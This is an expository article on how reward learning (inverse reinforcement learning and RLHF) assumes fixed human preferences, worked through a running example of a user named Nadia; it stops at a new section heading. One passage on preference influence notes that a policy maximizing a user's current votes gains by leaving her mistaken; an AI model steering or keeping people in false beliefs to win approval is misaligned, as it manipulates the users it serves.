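# The fixed-reward assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, Bradley-Terry reward models and RLHF

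## What a reward model assumes when it treats preferences as fixed

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from what they do or choose, and express it as a numerical function for a computer to maximize. The two best-known forms are inverse reinforcement learning, which learns from demonstrations of a task, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots from people's comparisons between outputs. Both usually treat the function as fixed, meaning that it represents one set of wants that stays the same throughout data collection and is unaffected by the system that learns it.

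### From behaviour to reward

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. A state $s$ describes the situation, and an action $a$ is what the system does in it. A reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each action in each state, with higher numbers for better actions. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt $x$, the action is the response $y$, and the policy is the language model.

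In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody has a formula for a good reply to a worried tenant, so researchers infer the reward from what people do. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of learning a reward function from an agent's behaviour. For example, a researcher might observe how someone drives and try to find the reward that would make that driving a sensible choice.

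*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial that describes the three steps of RLHF. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstrations (prompts paired with good responses). Then people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model $r_\theta(x,y)$, which scores any response, so that preferred responses tend to score higher. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to train the policy towards high scores, with a penalty for straying far from the model they started with.

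The reward parameter $\theta$ is the set of numbers that picks out one reward function from a family. The learner treats $\theta$ as an unknown constant that it can estimate more precisely with more data. Several papers identify this as an assumption. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) says that existing alignment methods assume static preferences, and calls this unrealistic. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) describes stationary preferences as a key assumption of current preference optimization. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) lists people's ability to give stable judgments on the spot among the central premises of RLHF.

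Treating preferences as fixed involves at least six assumptions, and a method can drop one while keeping the rest. For instance, Son and colleagues let the reward depend on the date but keep the distribution of prompts constant.

### Six claims inside one assumption

Take a user, Nadia, who talks to a chatbot for a year and now and then compares two of its answers. Suppose that she cares only about length, and let $\theta$ be the number of words she likes best. Her reward for an answer of $\ell(y)$ words is

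$$r_\theta(y) = -\frac{|\ell(y)-\theta|}{100},$$

so an answer loses a point for every hundred words by which it misses. Suppose also that she chooses as the Bradley-Terry model prescribes: she prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r_\theta(y)-r_\theta(y'))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function.

**Time-invariance** means that $\theta_t=\theta$ for every date $t$. Nadia violates only this assumption if she likes 400-word answers through June and 100-word answers from July on, for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Suppose she compares a 400-word answer with a 100-word answer equally often in each half of the year. She picks the long one with probability $\sigma(3)\approx 0.95$ in the first half and about 0.05 in the second. The pooled labels split evenly, and the only $\theta$ that fits an even split is 250, where the two answers score the same, even though she never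 wanted 250 words. A policy that gives 250-word answers scores 1.5 points below her favourite answer every day of the year, and collecting more labels in the same proportions only makes the estimate of 250 more certain.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons in every session. People changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6 to 20% of the time. These changes alone are compatible with a constant $\theta$, because someone who always has a 0.9 probability of picking patient A will still pick patient B one time in ten on average. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions, and the models differed more the further apart the sessions were, which is stronger evidence that preferences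 change.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1,260,967 blind votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept only models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against a mean of 17.1%. Yet among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. A Bradley-Terry reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so they don't change if rising standards lower both scores equally. These votes are therefore strong evidence that absolute ratings change over time, but much weaker evidence that comparisons do, although a flat win share could still hide a shift in taste, such as in preferred answer length.

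Some methods assume only that preferences stay fixed for short periods. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which learns from live human scoring of a simulated agent, compares scores only within windows of ten consecutive readings, about five seconds, because it assumes that a person's standard barely changes in that time.

**Exogeneity:** the path of $\theta$ is the same whichever policy the developers deploy, or

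$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)=P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi') \quad\text{for all } \pi,\pi'.$$

Preferences can depend on the policy even if they stay constant throughout labeling. Suppose the chatbot Nadia meets on 1 January settles her taste before she labels anything. A wordy chatbot leaves her liking 400-word answers, and a terse one leaves her liking 100-word answers. In both cases $\theta$ is constant from her first label to her last, so the dates in the log can't be used to detect the dependence, and the estimate holds only for the policy that was running.

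A change in $\theta$ is exogenous if it does not depend on what the learner does; online-learning papers call such a sequence oblivious. A change in $\theta$ or in the labels is endogenous if the deployed policy causes it, and the same literature calls this sequence adaptive. Son and colleagues study exogenous drift, with causes such as new information and cultural trends. To test for endogenous change, Carroll and colleagues define the natural reward evolution as the distribution of $\theta$-paths under a policy that does nothing, and say that a policy influences the reward if it produces a different distribution. The definition is clear but hard to apply, because we cannot tell from Nadia's votes what she would have come to like without a chatbot.

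The reward model assumes **one $\theta$ for everyone**, so $\theta^{(u)}=\theta$ for every labeller $u$. Suppose Nadia shares her account with her brother Karim. She prefers 100-word answers, he prefers 400-word answers, and neither preference ever changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general version of this example, in which one user prefers a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. If Karim casts most of the votes in spring and Nadia casts most of them in autumn, the log looks like that of one person whose taste shifted towards shorter answers.

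Research on online shopping has long attributed falling ratings of unchanged products to a change in who is rating them, since early buyers tend to like a product more than later ones do. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by following 24,508 voter identifiers for at least a month each. Within the same identifier, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month, which suggests that a change in who votes is not the only cause. However, the identifiers come from network addresses, so some may represent several people in one household, like Nadia's.

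**Independent labels:** once $\theta$ is given, one label carries no news about the next. With $q_i$ for the $i$-th query (a prompt and two responses) and $z_i$ for its label,

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_n\mid q_1,\dots,q_n,\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^n P(z_i\mid q_i,\theta).$$

Suppose Nadia prefers 250-word responses all year, so she is equally likely to choose a 400-word response or a 100-word one. One evening she compares forty such pairs, choosing on a whim in the first and repeating that choice in the other thirty-nine. Each label has the correct probability of one half, but the forty together hold only as much information as one. Lambert mentions a similar case, where a person's preferences shift while labeling many examples in a row, but the model still treats the labels as independent.

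The habit is common in published statistics too. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena like Chatbot Arena. They computed their main error margins by resampling votes as if each were independent, and they say this cannot account for people who vote repeatedly. If votes from the same person are positively correlated, the true margins are wider.

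The reward model assumes **one query distribution**, $q_i\sim\rho$ for every $i$. Suppose Nadia wants 300-word answers all year. In January she compares answers of 100 and 200 words and mostly picks the longer. By December the models write more, so she compares answers of 500 and 1,000 words and nearly always picks the shorter. Her taste appears to have reversed, even though her $\theta$ is the same.

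The January votes fit every $\theta$ of 200 or more equally well, because raising $\theta$ by one word increases the shortfall of both answers by the same amount. A developer who had only those votes could choose 800 words, match the data perfectly and predict the wrong winner in December.

Zeng and colleagues write the standard training loss with all comparisons drawn from a single prompt distribution and a single preference distribution. On live platforms, the way models are selected for comparison can vary. Chatbot Arena changed how often each model appeared as models were added and removed. Zilinskas and colleagues report that Compar:IA users had chosen both models themselves in 19% of the votes with a winner.

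**A correct choice model:** people really do turn rewards into choices by the rule in the likelihood,

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x,\theta)=\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y')\big).$$

Zeng and colleagues derive this rule by assuming that a person perceives each option's reward plus a random error and chooses the option with the larger total. If the errors are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, the logistic formula follows. Nadia violates only this claim if she prefers 100-word answers all year but, whenever both answers run past one screen, picks the one with more bold type without reading either. Her preference and her habit are both stable, but the learner still gets her reward wrong because it treats the shortcut as something she values.

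On Compar:IA, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, and an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds, after adjustment for the other measured features and for which model wrote the answer. Zilinskas and colleagues caution that a longer answer may also be more complete. We cannot tell from votes alone how much of either difference reflects the voters' reward and how much reflects errors in how they choose. Carroll and colleagues give a starker example, in which assuming that every chess player chooses well, apart from some noise, can lead to the conclusion that a beginner is trying to lose.

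### Changed preference, changed circumstance and learning

A fixed reward $r_\theta(s,a)$ can explain choices that vary with the state. If someone carries an umbrella only when it rains, the weather is part of the state and their taste in umbrellas hasn't changed. Nadia may likewise want 100 words on her phone and 400 at her desk. If the log records the device, a constant $\theta$ fits her preferences. If it doesn't, and she buys her first smartphone in July, the data will show the same reversal as if her taste had changed.

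Learning is different again. Perhaps she has only ever wanted to solve the problem in front of her quickly, and in July she discovers that a short answer and a follow-up question get her there sooner. Her reward for an answer at date $t$ then has two layers:

$$r_t(s,y)=\sum_o b_t(o\mid s,y)\,u_\theta(o),$$

where $o$ runs over outcomes, $b_t$ is her belief about which outcome the answer will lead to, and $u_\theta(o)$ is how much she values that outcome. A changed preference alters $\theta$, a changed circumstance alters $s$, and learning alters $b_t$. Her label depends only on the total, so the same run of votes can come from any of them.

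The difference may not matter for fitting a curve to votes, but it matters a great deal for what the chatbot should do next. If Nadia's circumstances changed, it should take the device into account. If she came to believe something false, it should probably correct her, whereas a policy that maximizes her current votes gains by leaving her mistaken. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to count a new belief as a new reward function, or to count not wanting breakfast just after eating it. But because today's reward-learning techniques do not separate these things, Carroll and colleagues let $\theta$ stand for a person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs and emotions. In their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), where $\theta$ can change, including through the AI's actions, a person's $\theta$ may therefore change while their deepest wants stay the same.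 One could instead put the entire cognitive state into $s$, so that every change counts as a change of circumstance, but they argue that this does not settle which version of the person should do the judging.

Tiredness fits none of these descriptions, because a tired labeller has not formed a new preference. In the terms used above, the labeller's choices violate the choice model or the independence assumption. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a person whose moral view has matured and ignore one whose attention has slipped, but they concede that it is hard to tell which has happened from choices alone.

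### Finding the line where a claim enters

Which of the six claims matters depends on the result that someone wants to prove. The way to find out is to go through the derivation, mark the line that uses each claim, and ask whether the conclusion still follows without it. The usual fit of a reward model, with $y_i$ for the response that won the $i$-th comparison and $y_i'$ for the one that lost, shows how this works:

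$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i)-r_\theta(x_i,y_i')\big).$$

The $\theta$ inside the sum has no index for date, policy or person. This assumes that preferences stay the same over time (time-invariance), are unaffected by the policy (exogeneity) and are shared by everyone. The function $\sigma$ is the choice model. The sum is the logarithm of a product of probabilities, which assumes that the comparisons are independent.

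The resulting error depends on which claim is false. If labels from the same evening are correlated, but the evenings are many and unrelated, the estimate still approaches the right value and only the usual error margin is too small. If $\theta$ changes in July, the estimate approaches 250 words, and correcting the error margin doesn't fix that. The query distribution $\rho$ isn't in the formula, but it matters when a developer infers from a good fit on past comparisons that the model will also score new answers well. Nadia's January votes could not support that inference because they did not distinguish 300 words from 800.

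## One reward for all demonstrations in inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reinforcement learning the data are demonstrations, which record the states someone passed through and the actions they took while doing a task. Let $s_{i,t}$ and $a_{i,t}$ be the state and action at step $t$ of the $i$-th demonstration. The standard model is Boltzmann choice, in which the demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled value. The likelihood of $N$ demonstrations is then

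$$L(\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{t}\frac{\exp\big(\beta Q_\theta(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta Q_\theta(s_{i,t},a')\big)}.$$

The value $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing with the same policy. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action, and when $\beta=0$ they choose at random.

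Both products use the same $\theta$ throughout, while the states and actions are indexed by demonstration and step. Shuffling the demonstrations, even if they were collected over a year, would therefore leave $L(\theta)$ unchanged for every $\theta$.

The same assumption appears less visibly inside $Q_\theta$, which sums future rewards. The model assumes that at every step the demonstrator plans as if the current reward function will stay the same. Giving each demonstration its own $\theta_i$ would remove time-invariance from the product over demonstrations but leave it in $Q$.

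### The same constant in different methods

Suppose Nadia, the chatbot user from the earlier examples, also teaches a self-driving car her commute. The commute has four stretches, and on each she can take the coast road or the motorway. The roads meet after every stretch, so one choice never restricts the next. For the first fifty drives she wants the sea view and takes the coast road the whole way. Then she loses interest in the view, wants speed, and takes the motorway the whole way for the next fifty.

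Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) starts from a known optimal policy and characterizes every reward function for which that policy is optimal. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, writes the condition for costs that depend only on the state. With rewards in place of costs it reads

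$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r\ge 0\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

$r$ lists one reward per state, $\gamma<1$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action $a$. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r$ is the long-run value of each state, so the policy must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. Nadia's first fifty drives require the coast road to be worth at least as much as the motorway, and her last fifty require the reverse. Because every inequality uses the same $r$, only a reward that makes the two roads equally valuable satisfies both requirements. A reward of zero in every state does so, but it also satisfies the inequalities for any other behaviour.

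*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines prior knowledge with the expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. The distribution expresses uncertainty about one function, not belief in a function that changes. Let $\theta$ be the reward of a motorway stretch minus that of a coast stretch, set $\beta=1$, and suppose the learner initially gives $-3$, $0$ and $3$ equal probability. The value $-3$ describes Nadia's first fifty drives well, and $3$ describes her last fifty well. After all 400 choices, the odds in favour of $0$ over either $-3$ or $3$ are more than $10^{148}$ to one.

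*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) assigns probabilities to whole trajectories. When actions have deterministic outcomes, a trajectory $\tau$ has probability proportional to $\exp(w\cdot f(\tau))$, where $f(\tau)$ counts features such as coast stretches and the weights $w$ serve as $\theta$. The gradient of the log-likelihood is $N$ times the difference between the average counts in the demonstrations and the average counts the model predicts. The likelihood is highest where these averages match, so the demonstrations affect the fitted $w$ only through their average counts. Nadia's drives average two stretches on each road. The fitted model therefore assigns the roads equal reward and gives each of the sixteen possible routes the same probability. It predicts that seven drives in eight will mix the roads, which she has never done.

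All of these methods return an answer whether or not one reward could have produced the data. Economists can test for this using Afriat's theorem, which Krishnamurthy presents. If an agent repeatedly spends a budget at known prices, a single utility function that increases in every good can explain all the purchases if and only if they contain no contradictory cycle. Say tea costs £1 and coffee £2, and Nadia spends £10 on two packs of tea and four of coffee. A month later the prices have swapped, and she spends £10 on four packs of tea and two of coffee. Each time she could have bought the other basket for £8, so no single utility function of this kind explains both purchases. Passing the test doesn't prove that her preferences stayed fixed, because a tea lover who became a coffee lover just as coffee became cheap would also pass.

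### What feature matching guarantees when the goal changes

When only sampled demonstrations are available, Ng and Russell approximate the reward by a weighted sum of features, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward has this form, $R^*(s)=w^*\cdot\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of $k$ known features between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. The value of a policy is then

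$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,w^*\cdot\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]=w^*\cdot\mu(\pi),\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

Time-invariance enters where $w^*$ moves outside the sum. The vector $\mu(\pi)$, called the feature expectations, now determines the value of the policy completely.

The algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy. It looks for the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats until the margin is at most $\epsilon$. It can then mix the policies on the list, drawing one at random at the start of each run, to get a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature expectations lie within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$. For every allowed $w$,

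$$|w\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E|\le\|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\le\epsilon.$$

Because this holds for all weights at once, the learner can match the demonstrator's performance without finding $w^*$. Abbeel and Ng point out that the learner may never find $w^*$. They also show that $m\ge\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ demonstrations suffice with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expectation.

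Now let each demonstration come from its own weights $w_i$ and its own policy $\pi_i$. Hoeffding's inequality requires independence and bounds, but the quantities need not share a distribution, so the same $m$ brings the observed average close to the mean of the $\mu(\pi_i)$. A policy that draws one of the $\pi_i$ at random has exactly that mean, so the algorithm can match it. The guarantee becomes

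$$\Big|\,w\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m w\cdot\mu(\pi_i)\Big|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every allowed } w.$$

The learned policy still does as well as the average demonstrator under any linear reward, including today's. But it may be far from the best policy for today's reward, because the average includes demonstrations by people with other goals, or by one person whose goals have since changed.

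Nadia's commute shows the size of the gap. A drive's score is the share of it spent on the road she wants. Each of her drives scored 1 by the preference she had when she made it. By her current preference, her first fifty drives score 0 and her last fifty score 1, an average of 0.5. The learned policy also scores 0.5, while staying on the motorway would score 1. The guarantee holds exactly, but the car spends half its time on a road she no longer wants.

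Abbeel and Ng also suggest that a designer could finish by inspecting the list of policies and picking one. In this example, if the algorithm starts from the coast-road policy, it adds the motorway policy and stops. The right policy is then on the list, but the designer needs to know what Nadia wants now in order to choose it.

Using only recent demonstrations also helps, but it leaves less data. For two features whose totals lie between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives a sufficient number of about 1,750 drives, or nearly five years of daily commuting with the driver's preference unchanged. Fewer would probably do, but every demonstration discarded as out of date has to be replaced.

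In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced each style from its own demonstration. The driver never collided in the "nice" style, but tried to hit other cars in the "nasty" style and had an average collision feature of 0.117. A learner that pooled these two demonstrations would aim for an average of about 0.058, which the driver did not want in either style.

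A change of goal in the middle of a demonstration causes a bigger problem. Suppose Nadia wants the view on the first two stretches of each drive and speed on the last two, so she takes the coast road for two stretches and then the motorway for two. A car that takes the motorway first and the coast road afterwards has the same totals (ignoring discounting) but gives her nothing she wants on any stretch. Because her weights change during the drive, they can't be factored out of the sum over time, so matching her totals guarantees nothing about her reward.

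### How much a time index gives away

An obvious fix is to let the reward differ at every step, written $r_t(s,a)$. But demonstrations don't fully determine even a fixed reward. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give the example of an agent that moves from A to B, which may like B or dislike A. If the reward can change over time, the same ambiguity exists at every step.

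The algebra is short. In a task of $T$ steps with $\beta=1$, define $V_t(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q_t(s,a)$, a smoothed version of the best value available in state $s$. Boltzmann choice gives $\log\pi_t(a\mid s)=Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)$, and $Q_t$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r_t(s,a)=\log\pi_t(a\mid s)+V_t(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

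Enough demonstrations determine $\pi_t$ but not $V_t$. Shehab and colleagues build on an earlier result that any choice of functions $V_0,\dots,V_{T-1}$, with $V_T=0$, yields a reward sequence that explains the policy perfectly. For a fixed reward and an unchanging policy over an unlimited horizon, $V$ must be the same function at every step. In a grid of 25 squares, a single function has 25 free numbers, while a separate function for each of 50 steps gives 1,250.

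We can set $V_t=0$ everywhere, which makes the reward equal to $\log\pi_t(a\mid s)$. The demonstrator then gets more reward for an action just because they were more likely to take it. Any policy that gives every action some probability, however foolish, is therefore optimal for some time-varying reward, so no demonstration could refute the model.

The choice of $V$ doesn't affect what a learner does in the environment where it saw the demonstrations. It matters once the car moves to another town, because the expectation in the formula uses the old town's transition probabilities, and the competing rewards can now make different actions optimal.

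The formula also assumes that the demonstrator knows how their goals will change and plans for it, since $V_{t+1}$ depends on later rewards. This assumption would suit someone who expects to be thirsty later, but not someone whose taste changes without warning.

A change in behaviour alone doesn't show that the reward has changed, either. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) assumes a stationary policy when the horizon is infinite, because the remaining horizon is then the same at every time step. When the task has an end, the policy can depend on the time step even though the reward does not, so someone whose wants stay the same may act differently as a deadline approaches.

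Shehab and colleagues narrow the possibilities by assuming that the reward has a simple structure, for example that it rarely changes. Their algorithm works backward from the last step, finds the longest final interval that a constant reward can explain, then repeats the search on the steps before it. This greedy search finds the smallest possible number of switches in polynomial time. Adding the same function of state to $V$ at every step of an interval turns one constant reward into another, so whether some constant reward fits the interval doesn't depend on the values assigned to its end. The algorithm can therefore settle each interval without reconsidering the later ones.

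The researchers tested the method on a 5×5 grid where the reward switched five times over 50 steps, and scored how well the recovered intervals matched the true ones (1 for a perfect match, about 0 for chance). Given the exact policy, the algorithm scored 1. With a million trajectories it scored 0.73 and found 3.5 switches on average, and with 200,000 it scored 0.39 and found 1.1. These were fairly small changes to a reward with no feature structure, so a reversal like Nadia's should be much easier to detect. However, the reward switched at the same steps in every trajectory, which let the researchers estimate the policy at each step from many repetitions. A person whose taste drifts over a year goes through each date only once, so their policy on that date can't be estimated this way.

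The other assumption is that rewards at different steps share a few features, $r_t=U\alpha_t$, where the columns of $U$ are the features and only the weights $\alpha_t$ vary. The matrix whose columns are the rewards at each step then has low rank. Minimizing rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimize the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard convex substitute. Unlike Abbeel and Ng, they don't need to know the features in advance.

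To test transfer, they used a grid with a home square and a water square, let the two weights follow a random walk, and computed policies for grids with different dynamics. They compared their method against a single fixed reward and against dynamic IRL (Ashwood et al., 2022), which assumes random-walk weights. The scores are log-likelihoods of trajectories generated under the true reward, so values closer to zero are better.

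| Reward used to compute the policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---:|---:|
| True time-varying reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward (Shehab and colleagues) | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Random-walk weights (Ashwood and colleagues) | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| One fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The fixed-reward method beat the random-walk method in the grid with barriers, even though the experiment was designed so that a fixed reward would be wrong. The comparison isn't quite even, since the researchers gave the fixed-reward method the true features and ran dynamic IRL on far fewer demonstrations because it scales poorly. But a model that allows for change can evidently do worse than one that doesn't if its extra flexibility leads it to fit noise.

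### What the relaxed models still hold fixed

Mixture models let different demonstrations pursue different goals. Babes and colleagues (2011) group trajectories by intention while fitting a reward to each group, and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) put a shared prior on the rewards behind different demonstrations. With $K$ intentions in proportions $\rho_j$, a simple mixture likelihood is

$$\prod_{i=1}^N\;\sum_{j=1}^K\rho_j\prod_t\pi_{\theta_j}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

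The mixture replaces the single $\theta$ with a fixed set $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$ in fixed proportions, and each trajectory keeps one intention from start to finish. It recovers both of Nadia's goals and gives each of her drives a probability of about one half, compared with one sixteenth under the pooled reward. It still gives even odds for the first stretch tomorrow, even though her last fifty drives were all on the motorway, because the likelihood ignores the order of the drives. The improvement over the pooled reward also depends on having several choices per drive. If the commute had only one stretch, a half-and-half mixture would make the same predictions as indifference.

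Dynamic IRL does use the order. Its reward weights can change at every step, but it treats large changes as improbable, so data from one step also helps estimate the weights at neighbouring steps. The features and the random-walk rule for changing their weights stay fixed. This rule suits a gradual loss of interest in sea views better than a sudden one. The model also can't represent a new goal, such as avoiding a toll, if none of the features captures it.

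A tracking method gives older data less weight. Suppose the car estimates how often Nadia takes the motorway by moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new drive. Fifty drives after her change of mind, the old drives carry only $0.9^{50}\approx0.5\%$ of the weight and the estimate is 99.5%, whereas a plain average gives 50%. The drawback is that the estimate never settles, because the latest few drives always count heavily.

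Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, use a constant step size for this purpose in a harder problem. Their observer watches agents take noisy gradient steps to increase an unknown reward. It uses those steps to generate random samples with density proportional to the exponential of the scaled reward, so samples are more common where the reward is higher. The reward then changes according to a Markov chain, a random process whose next value depends only on its present one. They analyze changes that are slower than the observer's algorithm, faster than it, and at the same rate. When the rates match, the estimates behave in the limit like a diffusion whose target switches at random, so they never converge to one reward. The observer doesn't need to know the chain, but the chain's transition probabilities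 are fixed and nothing the observer does affects them.

Cha (2025), in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, treats a simpler kind of decision, such as how a hospital divides beds between wards each week, and gives explicit rates. The decision in period $t$ minimizes a cost with parameter $\theta_t$. Working backwards from the decisions, the offline version chooses a whole path of parameters by minimizing

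$$\sum_{t=1}^T\mathcal{L}_t(\theta_t)+\lambda\sum_{t=2}^T d(\theta_t,\theta_{t-1}),$$

where $\mathcal L_t$ measures how badly $\theta_t$ explains the decision and $d$ is a distance. A very large $\lambda$ brings back a single $\theta$, and $\lambda=0$ treats each period as a separate problem. Cha warns that separate estimates can fluctuate wildly under noise even where each period has a unique answer.

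Cha bounds the regret, meaning the excess loss over a comparator, for data that arrive one period at a time. Regret grows at most like $\sqrt T$ against the best fixed parameter. If the comparator instead moves with the true $\theta$, the bound is of order $\sqrt T(1+V_T)$, where the variation budget $V_T$ is the total distance $\theta$ moves. Over 10,000 periods, one change of size 1 makes this expression 200. A hundred such changes make it 10,100, or more than one unit per period, which is too loose to be useful. The bound guarantees that average regret goes to zero only if $V_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. The method still assumes a fixed family of cost functions and known constraints, and low regret implies an accurate $\theta$ only when small errors in fit imply small errors in $\theta$.

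### Demonstrators who are still learning

A demonstrator's behaviour can also change through learning. Suppose Nadia wants the fastest route all year but takes the coast road until she discovers that the motorway is faster. In the likelihood, $\theta$ is still the same in every factor of both products, but the policy now has an index for what the demonstrator knows by the $i$-th demonstration. An algorithm that ignores this index may wrongly infer that Nadia preferred the coast road before she knew the motorway was faster.

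Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, asked how much such a demonstrator reveals. Their simulated learners start with a value of zero for every action in every state, act by Boltzmann choice on their current estimates, and update those estimates after each trajectory from the rewards they receive. The observer knows the learning rule, so for each candidate $\theta$ it can work out the rewards the learner would have received and the value estimates it would have formed, and then update the probability of that $\theta$. The comparison demonstrator is stationary and makes Boltzmann choices on the correct values from the start.

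Giles and Chan use two buttons to illustrate the advantage of learning. Button A gives an apple and B a banana, but with probability $\epsilon$ the outcomes swap. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the buttons are equivalent, so a stationary demonstrator who knows this presses at random and reveals nothing about which fruit they like. A learner who presses A and happens to get an apple will tend to press A again if they like apples, so the observer can learn about their preference from the change in behaviour.

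Watching a demonstrator learn can distinguish between rewards that lead to the same stationary policy. Giles and Chan constructed four such rewards, using the same kind of freedom as the $V$ terms above. Observing the stationary demonstrator did not change the observer's probabilities for the four rewards. Observing a learner for 500 trajectories at $\beta=5$ raised the observer's probability for the true reward to nearly 1, because the four rewards give a beginner different experiences as it learns.

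Learners aren't always more informative than stationary demonstrators. On a 5×5 grid with 25 candidate rewards, they were more informative when choices were noisy ($\beta=2$) but less informative when choices were reliable ($\beta=10$). In small random environments, each trajectory from a learner carried less information, but the whole series carried more. Giles and Chan suggest that a stationary demonstrator repeatedly shows what a good trajectory looks like, while a learner reacts to many different trajectories. These results come from simulations with known learning rules, which may or may not describe how people learn.

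After 181 trajectories on the grid, an observer that mistook a learner for a stationary demonstrator gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%, as did an observer that mistook a stationary demonstrator for a learner. Errors about the details of learning mattered less. When the parameter in the learner's rule was 0.5, observers that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%.

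Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, infer the reward from the direction in which a policy moves. They assume that the agent improves by gradient steps with a small, known learning rate, and that the observer sees every state and action. Since one trajectory says little about a policy, they pool $B$ consecutive trajectories and fit one policy to the bundle. Let each trajectory have $T$ steps and consecutive policies differ by at most $\epsilon$, so that the policy moves by at most $D=(B-1)\epsilon$ within a bundle. The expected squared error for the first policy in the bundle is then at most

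$$\frac{4}{BT}\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}+2D^2+\frac{4\gamma}{1-\gamma}D$$

with probability at least $(1-\delta)^2$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The first term shrinks as the bundle grows, and the other two grow because the policy changes within it. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\epsilon=0.0001$, $T=100$ and $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)=10$, the bound is 0.40 for a bundle of one, 0.07 for ten and 0.36 for a hundred. Anyone who estimates a drifting reward from a window of recent demonstrations faces the same compromise.

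Demonstrations are no better than votes for distinguishing learning from a change of mind. The reward formula with free $V_t$ can explain any sequence of policies, including a beginner's, as the optimal pursuit of shifting goals. Distinguishing the two requires an assumption about how people learn or evidence from outside the demonstrations, such as Nadia's answer when asked whether she knew in spring about the motorway.

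Researchers often let demonstrators practise before recording them, as a precaution. Giles and Chan found support for this, since an observer that mistook a learner for stationary was misled most by the earliest trajectories. But when the observer had the right model of learning, the early trajectories from one type of learner were the most informative, because the learner had so few past experiences that the observer could tell which one had caused each change in behaviour.

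## One score per option in Boltzmann and Bradley-Terry choice models

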